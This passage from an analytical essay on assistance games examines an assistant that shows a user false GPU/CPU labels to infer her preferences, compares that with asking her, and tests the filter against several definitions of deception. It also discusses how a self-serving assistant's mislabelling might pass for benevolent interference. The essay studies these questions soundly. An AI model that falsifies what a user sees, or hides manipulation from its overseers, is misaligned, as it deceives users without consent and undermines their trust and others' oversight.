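Agreeing on a code is difficult because the reverse code works equally well. She could pick the first node to mean "CPU" and the second to mean "GPU". The table gives the expected total for an honest display of two CPU nodes, under the earlier payoffs and assumptions.

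| Human | Assistant guesses | Assistant reads first node as "GPU" | Assistant reads first node as "CPU" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks her favourite brand | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Picks first node to mean "GPU" | 5.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Picks first node to mean "CPU" | 5.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

If the two players use opposite codes, the assistant gets the second job wrong every time. A human who thinks the assistant is equally likely to read her code either way expects 5.5 from using a code and 6 from picking her favourite brand. So if she has no idea how the assistant will interpret her choice, she should choose as a myopic person would, even if she cares about the second job.

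However, she does not need to be very sure of the assistant's reading. If it reads the first node as "GPU" with probability p, and otherwise as "CPU", the matching code earns 0.5 + 10p on average, which is more than 6 when p is above 0.55. A weak reason to expect one reading over the other would be enough, but the game as described has none, because swapping the nodes would turn each code into the other.

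Two more codes use the brand instead of the position. Intel means "GPU" in one and "CPU" in the other. When the preferences for type and brand are independent, all four codes do equally well.

Research on zero-shot coordination studies this kind of problem, in which partners must cooperate with no chance to agree on conventions beforehand. Emmons and colleagues cite two papers on it, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* by Hu and colleagues (2020) and *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* by Treutlein and colleagues (2021). They use these to support the idea that, when a game has several optimal pairs, some are more plausible because they demand simpler behaviour from the human. The filter is simpler in this sense because the human reads the labels and picks the one she likes, which she would do without any agreement.

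Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted that finding an optimal pair is different from getting two real players to use it. They described the optimal pair as the best that the human and the robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns her preferences. They left the case of several optimal pairs to later work.

An assistant that can send messages could close the gap by telling the human which code it will use. That would be enough for a human who cares about the second job, but not for a myopic one.

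### Signals that start from an ordinary choice

A person can sometimes inform an assistant without prior agreement if her ordinary choices already carry some meaning. In the office-supplies game, the human who teaches relies on this when she makes one of each item, because she knows how a robot that expects a greedy human will interpret that choice.

This is an example of a more general result from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who showed that in an optimal pair of policies, the human does not always act as an expert working alone would. They assumed that the human knows her own preferences and can predict what the robot will infer. They concluded that designers should expect users to depart from expert behaviour to communicate.

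*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a July 2026 paper, examines when one round of such reasoning is enough. It starts with a robot that expects the human to act as if she were alone. The human anticipates how this robot will respond and chooses accordingly. A more sophisticated robot then interprets her choice, assuming she reasoned this way.

In the paper's example, a human and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. A correctly placed block earns 1 and a misplaced block loses 1.

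Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the human wants the wide shape, and she places her block at the side. Someone building the wide shape alone would always do this, and someone building the tall shape would do it half the time. The simple robot's belief in the wide shape rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. It still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain she wanted the tall shape. She therefore has no way to get the wide shape, and the same is true whenever the robot's initial belief in it is below one third.

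A human who wants the tall shape does best to put her block on top, because then the robot cannot mistake her goal. A robot that knows this can conclude that she wants the wide shape if she puts the block at the side. She gives up nothing by signaling this way, since each placement is correct for the shape it signals.

The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair in action-separable games. In these games, a human who reasons this way has different best actions for different goals, so her action always identifies her goal. She loses nothing by signalling, and the team earns as much as it would if the robot had known her goal from the start.

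The theorem relies on a strong assumption about the human, since its proof applies in the limit where she never misses an advantage, however small. If she wants the tall shape, a block on top is better than one at the side only because the simple robot sometimes makes mistakes and is slightly more likely to make one after a block at the side. By the paper's formulas, this advantage is only about 0.017, compared with a payoff of 2 for a finished shape, when the robot starts with a 1% belief in the wide shape and has the error rate used for most of the paper's plots. The paper checks the results by calculation, without human participants.

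The node game is not action-separable. A simple assistant expects the human to pick her favourite brand, so it learns nothing about GPUs from her choice between two CPU nodes. A human who thinks one step ahead realises that neither choice will affect the assistant's guess, so she picks her favourite brand too. An assistant that predicts this learns nothing more, and further rounds of reasoning don't change the result. Using the CPU choice to signal her GPU preference would also lower her payoff by 0.5 on average.

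This changes if the two preferences are even slightly related. Suppose 51% of people who prefer GPU nodes like Intel, and 51% of those who prefer CPU nodes like AMD. Choosing the Intel node is then weak evidence of preferring GPUs, and an assistant that always acts on the more likely preference will schedule a GPU node. A human who prefers GPUs and AMD can anticipate this and pick the Intel node, giving up 1 to gain 10. Everyone who thinks one step ahead now chooses based on whether they prefer GPUs or CPUs, and Intel comes to mean "GPU" without any agreement. The expected total for two CPU nodes is 10.51. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* compares such conventions to Schelling focal points, solutions that people converge on because they stand out. In its model, the choice that stands out is the one a person would make if she were choosing only for herself.

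### A person who is still learning what she likes

In all of these games the human knows her own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a person who has to discover them. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, without knowing each one's average reward. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm and the robot decides which arm to pull. She sees the resulting reward, but the robot sees only her suggestions.

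Chan and colleagues proved that the robot can help under the fairly weak condition that the human suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot tries every arm occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm she has suggested most often. In the long run, the average loss per round falls to zero. Without this exploration, if she always suggests the arm that looks best so far and the robot copies her most frequent suggestion, the two can get stuck on a bad arm forever.

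Playing better alone does not guarantee that a human will do better with a robot's help. For example, a human might stay with an arm after a success and switch to another at random after a failure. If she plays alone, she keeps returning to bad arms, however long she plays. But a robot that knows her strategy can infer from her suggestions whether each pull succeeded. When every reward is either 0 or 1, the robot can then do as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly.

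The human can communicate just as well with a pure code, suggesting one arm after every failure and another after every success, regardless of what she thinks of either arm. She loses nothing by doing this because the robot can ignore the suggestion and pull a different arm. In the node game, however, her choice takes effect. Chan and colleagues also tested versions in which the human's choices take effect, and noted that a purely communicative strategy no longer makes sense in them.

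They showed that if the robot picks a wrong arm with probability at most f, her suggestions so far must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which of the N arms is best. With four arms and an error rate of 10%, this is 0.8 bits. The condition is necessary but not sufficient.

In their experiments, a neural network learned to assist simulated humans choosing among four arms over 50 rounds. They measured regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. An assisted human who repeated an arm after a success and switched after a failure had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Across strategies, regret was lower when the human's first five choices revealed more about the best arm (correlation −0.82).

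The robot also needed a correct model of how she chose. When it assumed that she already knew the best arm and only made occasional mistakes, most of the learning strategies did worse with its help than without it. The human who stays or switches had about twice as much regret as when the robot modelled her correctly. All of the humans were simulated, which Chan and colleagues list as a significant limitation.

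### Learning a code by repetition

Two players who cannot agree on a convention in advance may be able to develop one if they play repeatedly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (July 2026) gave algorithms that let a human and an assistant do this when both see the reward after each round. Because the human's preference can change between rounds, the assistant has to learn what her actions mean, not just what she liked last time.

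The human does most of the planning. Her algorithm uses past preferences to work out a good policy for both players, and she plays her half. She rarely changes the plan, so that the assistant has time to adjust. The assistant only needs to know its available actions and what it observes of her actions and the rewards. For each of her actions, it runs a separate trial-and-error procedure that can adapt when the best response changes.

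The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Over T rounds, the algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that pair's total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

If the human and the assistant agree before play on a code that maps sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as √T. When the human changes her plan, she uses a sequence of actions to tell the assistant its new policy, so it doesn't have to find the policy by experiment. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds would be 0.01 per round with the code and 0.1 without it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do not settle whether the √T rate is possible without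 a prior agreement.

The guarantees also require that her preferences do not depend on how the game has gone. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, then in some games any pair of learners would lose a fixed amount per round on average, however long they played. The players randomise separately, so they cannot switch codes unpredictably and still be sure of matching.

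In a repeated version of the node game, a human could teach the assistant a code by always picking the first of two CPU nodes when she wanted a GPU for the next job. If the assistant saw how well each later job went, it would eventually learn that scheduling a GPU after that choice leads to better results. Until then, she would lose 0.5 on average each time two CPU nodes came up, while sending a signal the assistant could not yet interpret.

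## Why does the incentive vanish when the human can state her preferences?

A human who can write "I prefer GPU nodes" does not have to teach the assistant a code or give up the processor she likes. Emmons and colleagues add a communication channel for such messages to the model. They prove (Theorem 5.3) that any POAG with free channels in both directions has at least one optimal policy pair in which the human is naive and the assistant does not interfere at either the action level or the policy level.

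### What the channel adds to the game

Definition 3.5 adds a channel to an ordinary POAG. If the channel runs from the human to the assistant, each of her actions consists of something she does and a message she sends, and each of the assistant's observations consists of what it would have seen anyway and her message. The message always arrives unaltered and does not affect the state, the reward or anything else the players see. A channel from the assistant to the human works the same way with the roles reversed.

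The human sends her message in the same step as she acts, so the assistant receives it together with whatever it sees of her choice. In the node game, the message arrives in time for the second job.

The channel must be large enough for the sender to share all private information. Emmons and colleagues therefore require a distinct message for each of the sender's possible observations. But their formula for the human's channel counts the assistant's observations instead of hers, which looks like a slip. If the assistant had only one possible observation, the formula would allow a channel with only one possible message, which couldn't convey any information.

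For the theorem to work, the human must be able to send both what she has seen and her preference parameter θ. The model lists θ separately from her observations, so counting only the observations is not quite enough. The node game needs only two messages, "GPU" and "CPU", because the assistant never has to choose between brands.

### Why both directions are needed

Proposition 5.2 still holds when there is a channel from the assistant to the human, because although the assistant can ask which type of node she prefers, she has no free way to answer.

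Letting the human send messages to the assistant removes the incentive to interfere with observations in the node game, but not in the package-list game, where the assistant is the one with information to share.

An assistant that faced both problems, one after the other, would need both channels, because with only one it would still have to interfere in one of the two games. If the assistant has no private information, as in the node game, a channel from the human is enough.

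### How the argument works

The current version of the paper contains no proof of Theorem 5.3 and does not define the theorem's phrase "assumes honesty". The phrase most naturally means that the human takes the assistant's messages at face value, just as a naive observer trusts her screen.

The argument can be reconstructed from the proof sketch of an earlier result, Theorem 4.5. With a channel from the assistant to the human, some optimal pair has no interference at the action level and a human who observes naively. The assistant reports everything it sees, so she can work out when it would have interfered, and she blurs her own view to match. A second channel allows the same kind of replacement for her signals:

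1. Start with an optimal pair in which neither player randomises.
2. Let both players report everything. The human sends θ at the start, and each player passes on every new observation.
3. Wherever the assistant would have interfered, let it take the more informative action instead. The human knows when this happens and blurs what she sees.
4. Wherever the human would have given up some immediate reward to send a signal, let her pick the option she likes best and put the signal in her message. The assistant responds to the message as it would have responded to the signal.

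The last step applies only where her choice does not affect the state, because the definition of acting naively restricts her only there. Her immediate reward does not fall and the rest of the game is unchanged, so the new pair is at least as good as the old one, which was optimal.

Reporting everything also matters for the policy-level test. If the assistant withheld something useful, it could have followed a rule with the same effects that gave her more information, so withholding would count as interference. Choosing the rule that leaves her least uncertain about the state, as in the proof of Theorem 4.7, excludes the other kinds of policy-level interference. Replacing any remaining interfering actions cannot make her more uncertain, so the resulting rule passes both tests.

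The reconstruction needs a condition that the printed theorem omits, because a choice can give the players new information as well as earn a reward and send a signal. Suppose a server is equally likely to be up or down, and the human can check it, which reduces the reward by 0.1. Checking does not change the server, but a later decision worth 10 depends on the server's state. In every optimal pair she checks, since guessing would lose 5 on average. A myopic human does not check, because checking lowers the immediate reward, and no message can help when neither player knows the server's state.

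If "naive" in the theorem includes acting naively, as the paper suggests when introducing it, this is a counterexample. The theorem would hold if it also required that, when the human's choice does not affect the state, it does not determine what either player learns about the world. The node game meets this condition because the assistant learns only which node she picked.

Theorem 4.2's condition on the assistant's own observations is less of a problem here. If the assistant misses information by taking the more informative action, the human can send that information. Her message arrives one step later than the observation would have, so the condition still matters if the assistant has to act in between.

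Emmons and colleagues give another argument for channels. If the players share all their private information, the game becomes a decision problem with a single player who sees only part of the state. Solving such a problem is PSPACE-complete, which is still hard but probably easier than the NEXP-hard problem of finding an optimal pair in a general POAG.

### Better than the filter

In the node game, the coded choice only ties with the filter, but a free message beats both. When two CPU nodes are available, the message raises the total from 10.5 to 11, because the human gets the node she wants and the assistant also learns her preferences.

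Once she can send the message, the assistant gains nothing by also running the filter. It would learn her type from the message anyway, and the filter would still leave her with the wrong brand half the time. The theorem states only that interference is unnecessary, but in this game interference now lowers the total.

She also has no reason to lie, because the assistant's reward is the same as hers. If she prefers GPUs and writes "CPU", she just loses 10 in reward. A buyer, by contrast, may hide from a seller how much she is willing to pay, because the seller would use the answer against her.

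But shared rewards do not determine what a message means. The human and assistant would do equally well if "GPU" meant "CPU", as long as both knew it. The theorem guarantees only that some optimal policy pair works as described. In practice, words have an advantage over the coded choice because people and assistants already share a language, so they know what "GPU" means before the game starts but not what choosing the first node would mean.

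### When the channel is too narrow

The theorem assumes that the channel can carry everything the human knows. Suppose the assistant later has to make two decisions worth 10 each, one about the type of node and one about the amount of memory, but the human can send only "yes" or "no", so her message can answer only one question. If she is myopic and the assistant still needs to know her other preference, the filter may again be the assistant's best way to learn it. For example, she could state her preference about memory while the filter revealed her preference about type.

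In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that can act at once, wait for the human's approval or switch itself off. Each player sees only part of the situation, and sending messages carries no penalty. They proved that giving either player more possible messages never lowers the best expected payoff the players can achieve, since they can ignore the extra ones. If the human can report everything she sees, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant never waits for approval. If the assistant can report everything it sees, there is one in which it always waits. But in some games, giving the assistant more messages, short of letting it report everything, makes it wait strictly less often in optimal play. In others, taking messages away from the human has the same effect.

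### When asking has a cost

Real messages take time and attention. Let c be the value the human loses by answering a question about her favourite type. As before, a is the value of her favourite brand now, B the value of her favourite type later, and q the probability of the likelier type. The table gives the expected totals when both nodes are CPU nodes. The last two columns use a = 1, B = 10 and q = 0.5.

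| What the assistant does | Expected total | If c = 0.2 | If c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the display alone and guesses | a + qB | 6 | 6 |
| Turns on the filter | a/2 + B | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Asks, and she answers | a + B − c | 10.8 | 10.2 |

Asking is better than interfering when c < a/2. The assistant learns her type either way, so the value of the later job doesn't affect this choice. Only the bother of a question (c) and the average loss from getting the wrong brand (a/2) matter. Asking is better than guessing when c < (1 − q)B, where (1 − q)B = 5 with these numbers.

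The losses from the filter and from the question can both be measured in time. If the wrong brand of processor delayed her job by a minute, the filter would lose her 30 seconds on average, and a question that took ten seconds to answer would be better. If the two brands differed by only five seconds, the filter would lose her 2.5 seconds on average, and she would be better off without the question. The case for interference is therefore strongest when the options it confuses are almost equally good.

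The threshold is lower if the assistant can choose well where to place the false label. In the earlier example, where it was 90% sure of each preference, the filter's expected loss was 0.18a, so the loss from asking a question would have to be smaller than that.

Questions are also more flexible than the filter. The assistant has to turn the filter on before the human looks at the nodes, and the filter reveals her type only if she then makes a choice. With a question, the assistant can wait until after she has chosen, and can skip asking if a genuine choice between a GPU node and a CPU node has already revealed her type.

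### A myopic human may not answer

The calculation assumes that she answers. A strictly myopic human would not send a message that lowered her immediate reward, even if it benefited her later. Theorem 5.3 depends on all messages being equally good for her now, which is true when sending them doesn't change her immediate reward. She can then send a true one and still count as acting naively.

If sending a message reduced the payoff by even 0.001, a myopic human would stay silent, and the assistant would be back in the original node game. Its best policy would be to turn on the filter, for an average payoff of 10.75 over all four pairs, although a message would have brought the average to almost 11. With a strictly myopic human, the incentive to interfere disappears only when the reduction is zero, rather than fading gradually as the reduction shrinks.

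The assistant could get around this by making the question part of the task. Suppose a box appears with two buttons, "GPU" and "CPU", and her job does not start until she clicks one. Both buttons take the same effort, so she loses nothing by clicking the true one. She still bears c, but she can no longer avoid it by staying silent. The assistant should then show the box if c is below a/2.

A person who ignores every benefit beyond the present moment is an extreme case. Someone might be willing to spend two seconds answering a question that will save her an hour tomorrow, yet never think to pick the wrong processor as a signal. She would be myopic about signaling through her choices but not about answering questions, so the assistant could ask her without a box.

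### Asking once or asking every time

Emmons and colleagues accept asking for a single decision but set it aside as too cumbersome for an assistant with many.

In the model, θ is fixed for the whole game, so a human who says once that she prefers GPU nodes settles every later decision that depends on that preference. If c is 0.8 and the assistant makes a hundred such decisions, asking once lowers her payoff by an average of 0.008 per decision. Having many decisions is therefore a reason to ask early. The filter has no advantage here, since it also needs to reveal the preference only once.

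The best reply is that people's preferences have many dimensions. With 20 independent yes-or-no preferences, θ has 2²⁰ possible values, or a little over a million. The human would need to answer 20 questions to state all her preferences, and many of these questions might concern decisions that never came up.

The assistant could wait and ask about each preference the first time it mattered. Each time, it would face the same comparison between the burden of one more question and the harm of one more distorted choice. More dimensions strengthen the case for interference only if questions become more burdensome as they accumulate. Suppose the first question reduces the human's utility by 0.1, the second by 0.2, and so on, while each filter reduces it by 0.5. The assistant should then ask the first four questions. A fifth question would be as bad as a filter, and after that interference is better,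 provided each further preference is still worth learning.

Interference also becomes harder when the human's preferences have many dimensions. For each preference, the assistant needs an occasion when it can make the options appear to differ in the right way without leaving her much worse off. Asking her doesn't require such an occasion, and the assistant could even ask about several preferences at once or let her write a general instruction such as "always choose the cheapest node that can finish by morning".

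### What assistants gain by asking

Builders of language-model assistants use similar rules to decide when the assistant should ask. In *Value of Information* (2026), the assistant estimates how much the answer would improve its decision on average, and asks only if this gain exceeds a fixed penalty per question. In the node game, the gain would be (1 − q)B. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) bases the penalty on the number of words in the message. There is no penalty up to a set length, after which it rises steadily to 1 at twice that length. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models people in a similar way, as asking when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve with full information.

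The rules for assistants cover a choice between asking and acting at once. In the node game, the assistant can also use a filter to change the display, so asking is worthwhile only when the loss from asking is smaller than both the value of the answer and the loss from using the filter.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from the instructions in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, and tested models with and without the ability to interact with a user. Interaction improved performance on the incomplete tasks by up to 74%, but the models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. This would also hamper an assistant that used implicit queries, because it cannot design a filter to reveal a preference it does not realise is missing.

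Training can improve an assistant's questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) includes a study in which people answered questions from an assistant either before or after it was trained. The trained assistant's results were closer to a reference. It asked fewer yes-or-no questions, and people gave fewer hedged or speculative answers. It also used 1,420 fewer tokens (words or parts of words) per round, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions.

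That saving was only in computation. The assistant's internal reasoning fell by 1,551 tokens per round, but the text it showed to users grew by 131 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, so they had more to read.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) compared people who answered clarifying questions with people whose assistant asked none. Those who answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and felt less need to double-check the response. Trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. The average usefulness rating was 5.6 with questions and 5.4 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

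They also found the responses no harder to evaluate, with mental demand ratings averaging 3.6 with questions and 3.8 without (p = 0.53). This is weak evidence about c because the rating covers the effort of judging the response but not the effort of answering the questions. The gain in satisfaction suggests that some people may like being asked, in which case c could be close to zero or even negative.

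### What the questions cost people

Some tests of coding assistants try to account for the user's effort. *ClarEval* (2026) evaluated eleven assistants and penalised redundant questions, on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the same 100 software projects and scores both their clarification and the finished programs. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, plays the client. A simulated client can show whether an assistant asks for the right information, but it does not get tired or lose its train of thought.

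How much a question burdens the human also depends on when the assistant asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Adamczyk and Bailey, which found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their tasks. If the assistant doesn't need an answer until the second job, it could wait for a natural break. The filter can work only while she is choosing a node, but it does not interrupt her.

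*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) comes closest to the situation that Emmons and colleagues describe, because it considers several tasks that share one person's attention. If an assistant looks for missing information itself, the person stays free to help with other tasks. But it can also ask her and work on something else until she replies. A large number of decisions is therefore a reason to ask less, because her attention is scarcer, but it also makes waiting for a reply less wasteful, because the assistant has more to do in the meantime. The number of decisions alone does not show that asking is too cumbersome.

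### When people misstate their preferences

Another advantage of the filter is that the human believes she is making a real choice. If no GPU node is available and the assistant asks which type she would prefer, or shows her two nodes labelled as imaginary, she has to predict what she would choose.

People often predict their own choices badly. Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies. In the median comparison, the hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the actual one, and in some it was many times larger.

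Exaggeration of this kind need not matter in the node game. If the human overstates the value of both types by 35%, she still names the one she prefers. It matters when the assistant has to weigh her answer against something she hasn't exaggerated, such as a price. Suppose a GPU node is worth 10 more to her than a CPU node, but she says 13.5. If the GPU node costs 12 more to rent, an assistant that believes her will rent it, and she will be 2 worse off than with the CPU node.

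If she sometimes names the wrong type, the message loses much of its advantage. Let h be the probability that her answer matches what she would choose, and assume her choice between the filtered labels is always accurate. When both nodes are CPU nodes, asking gives a payoff of a + hB − c, which is better than interfering only if **c + (1 − h)B < a/2**. With a = 1 and B = 10, her answer must be right more than 95% of the time even if c = 0. If it is right 98% of the time, c must be less than 0.3.

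The required accuracy rises with the value of the later decision. If B were 100, the answer to a free question would have to be right more than 99.5% of the time for asking to beat the filter. But with that much at stake, the assistant could ask a second question, or let her check its decision before it took effect.

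## Does the query work only if the human is deceived?

A filter that labels a CPU node as a GPU node shows the human a false statement. Emmons and colleagues still call this interference rather than deception, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can keep calibrated beliefs. Calibration means, for example, that the things she considers 90% likely turn out to be true nine times in ten.

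### What she can work out

If the assistant follows a fixed policy, and the human knows that policy and the rules of the game, she can work out the probability of every state of the world from her own observations (Proposition 2.2). The proof treats the assistant as part of her environment, so the hidden state includes everything the assistant has seen and done. She then updates on her observations as she would if she were alone. The proof holds whatever actions the assistant takes, including those that interfere with her observations.

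Proposition 2.3 extends this to repeated games in which the assistant changes its policy between rounds, provided the human knows the first policy and the rule for changing it. She can also be uncertain of the policy, as long as she has a calibrated prior over the possible policies.

In the node game, a user who knows the filter's rule and sees "GPU, CPU" believes there is a 50% chance that the labels are accurate, and they are accurate half the time. So her beliefs are calibrated, but she is less sure than she would be with an honest display.

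All of this depends on what the user knows. A user who has never heard of the filter is certain that the first node is a GPU node, and she is wrong half the time. If the query worked only on such a user, "deception" would be a more accurate word for it than "interference".

### What an informed user does

The following calculation is not in the paper. It uses the same payoffs and assumptions as before.

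Suppose a user who prefers GPUs and knows how the filter works sees "GPU, CPU". If the labels are accurate, the first node earns her 1 and the second earns 0. If both are CPU nodes, each is equally likely to have her favourite brand of processor, so either earns 0.5 on average. Since the two cases are equally likely, choosing the first node earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and choosing the second earns 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

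Even if she cares only about the present job, she follows the label and so reveals that she prefers GPUs. A user who prefers CPU nodes reveals her preference in the same way. The informed user is myopic but does not observe naively, and the assistant still achieves an expected total of 10.75, the same as with a user who believes every label.

More generally, if a share g of the displayed choices between a GPU node and a CPU node is genuine, following the label earns (1 + g)/2 on average and going against it earns (1 − g)/2. The difference is g, so in principle she does better by following the label if any of the choices are genuine. But if only one in a hundred were genuine, the difference would be just 0.01, which might not be worth the effort of reading the label.

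If no displayed choice is ever genuine, she earns 0.5 whichever node she picks, so she has no reason to prefer either. The same is true of the cruder screen that always reads "GPU, CPU", because an informed user knows that it contains no information about the nodes. She might still pick by the label out of habit, but not because of her preferences.

The query can also fail if the false labels depend on the brand. Suppose half the displayed choices are genuine, and in the rest the filter always puts the false GPU label on the Intel node. An informed user can then infer that the node labelled "GPU" is either a real GPU node or an Intel CPU node. The other node is either the CPU node in a genuine choice or the AMD node in a false one.

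| What she prefers | Expected reward from the node labelled "GPU" | Expected reward from the node labelled "CPU" |
|---|---|---|
| GPU and Intel | 1 | 0 |
| GPU and AMD | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CPU and Intel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CPU and AMD | 0 | 1 |

Half of the users are now indifferent. If they pick at random, the assistant identifies the type correctly only three times in four, and the expected total falls to 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25, slightly below the 8.5 for an honest display. If fewer than half the displayed choices are genuine, these users do better picking by brand. Everyone then does so, and the assistant learns nothing about types, even when a GPU node really is on offer.

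This matters because a filter that tracks the brand can lose less payoff than the alternative, as it did when the assistant was 90% sure of each preference. If the user in that example knows the rule, there is an 18% chance that she is one of the indifferent users. A little randomness in the filter removes the indifference. If the filter puts the label on the Intel node nine times in ten, a user who prefers GPUs and AMD earns 0.55 by following the label and 0.45 by going against it.

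### Does the assistant deceive her?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The node assistant doesn't clearly fit this definition, because it turns the filter on without knowing which nodes are on offer, so it doesn't know whether any particular label is false.

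In a similar puzzle from the Encyclopedia, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real rabbit also lives. Evelyn sees the fake and reports a rabbit, but Alyce cannot tell which rabbit Evelyn saw. The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of deception covers this case because it requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim. By that definition, the assistant deceives an uninformed user whenever both nodes are CPU nodes. This user also believes that nothing has altered her screen, which the assistant knows is false. An informed user holds neither belief, so neither definition applies to her.

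A formal definition developed by Ward and colleagues gives a different answer. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set it out, one agent deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

- it intentionally causes the other's decision,
- the other has a false belief about the claim, and
- it does not itself believe the claim.

The definition refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would leave it no reason to prefer its policy to some alternative.

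Suppose a user prefers GPUs and AMD, both nodes are CPU nodes, and the GPU label is on the Intel one. The claim being tested is that the node labelled "GPU" is better for her. If she is uninformed, she picks that node, as she would if she had observed the claim to be true. She would have picked the other node if she had observed the claim to be false, so she believes the claim, which is false. The assistant intends her choice, because it would have no reason to run the filter if she were certain to reveal her type anyway. It has no belief about the claim, since it would schedule the second job the same way whether or not the claim was true. All three conditions hold, so the assistant deceives her.

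An informed user behaves in exactly the same way, so the verdict is the same, even though she correctly considers the claim only 75% likely. The definition works this way in Sahbane and colleagues' example, where a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and always stands its ground. An attacker who knows this holds back, and when the defender happens to be weak, the attacker counts as falsely believing it to be strong.

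If the GPU label is on the AMD node instead, the claim is true and the assistant does not deceive the user about it. By this test, the assistant deceives both kinds of user in exactly the rounds where the label leads them to the wrong brand. The result depends on which claim is tested. A user who learned only that the first node was not a GPU node would know she had two CPU nodes but not which was which. She might then pick either, so the test has no clear result for that claim.

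*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) also allows that someone who understands the other player's strategy can be deceived. Sobel defines deception as choosing a message that leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. The assistant does not know what the nodes are, but if we treat the filter as the sender, the informed user counts as deceived. When both nodes are CPU nodes, the false label leaves her thinking there is an even chance of a real GPU node, while she would have known from an accurate description that there was none. Sobel distinguishes deception from lying, which depends only on a message's accepted meaning, and from damage, which depends on the decision that follows.

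The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception more broadly, as a signal that leads to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system, whether or not the system intends this. The uninformed user's case fits this definition too, although anything that benefits this assistant also benefits her.

The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses a related puzzle about a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey meets the signal equally often from mates and predators, the signal no longer moves the prey's estimate in the wrong direction, so it is unclear whether it still deceives. In the node game, a false label does move the informed user's estimate in the wrong direction. Seeing "GPU, CPU" raises her probability that the first node is a GPU node from one in four to one in two. If the labels were uninformative, they would not change her estimate, but she would also have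 no reason to follow them.

So the query can work even if the user isn't mistaken about the filter, but when she chooses, she must be unable to tell which labels are false.

### Consent, trust and the view from outside

When both nodes are CPU nodes, the user loses 0.5 on average from the filter without being asked whether she minds. In the model, the assistant shares her goals in the sense that it maximises her expected reward, but that does not mean it has her permission. Any loss also comes before any gain, and most users may never see a gain.

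*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes four risk levels for research on deceptive systems, and treats disclosure and consent as reasons to rate deception as less risky. The lowest level includes tutorials that reveal the deception to participants immediately. The next covers longer deception in bounded or consented settings, with more safeguards. The paper reports no experiments on how people react to deception, but by analogy, a hidden filter on a working cluster would have neither the disclosure nor the consent that lowers the risk in these cases.

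Trust also has no value in the model, because the rewards come from two jobs and then the game ends. A real user who found a false label might start checking every screen by hand, including the accurate ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carson describes lying as inviting someone to rely on a statement and betraying that trust. A status screen invites reliance in much the same way.

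The user may well discover the false label. A user who prefers GPUs always picks the node labelled as having one, so half her jobs run on a node without the hardware she expected. A user who prefers CPU nodes never receives a mislabelled one, because the false label is always on the node she rejects. If users are evenly split and those who prefer GPUs always notice, the chance of discovery on the first job is one in four. The filter raises the expected total by 2.25, so it stops being worthwhile if discovery reduces the value of later dealings by more than 9, which is less than the value of the second job.

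Another objection is that an outsider would struggle to tell this query from interference meant to serve someone else. Suppose a cluster's owner wants to fill its unpopular AMD nodes and has the assistant label them as GPU nodes. A screenshot would look the same as one from the well-meaning filter.

Records of many rounds would help show why the assistant interferes. In the model the human's preferences are fixed, so once the assistant has learned her type it has no reason to interfere again. If it kept showing her false labels, or ignored what her choice had revealed when doing a second job, its behaviour would need another explanation. A bias towards one brand would be weaker evidence, because a benevolent assistant may put the label on the brand it expects her to like. A self-serving assistant that mislabelled nodes only for new users might never be distinguishable from a benevolent one.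 Starace and colleagues avoid having to judge motives by classifying research according to what a deceptive mechanism could do, whatever the researcher intends.

### Would disclosure spoil the query?

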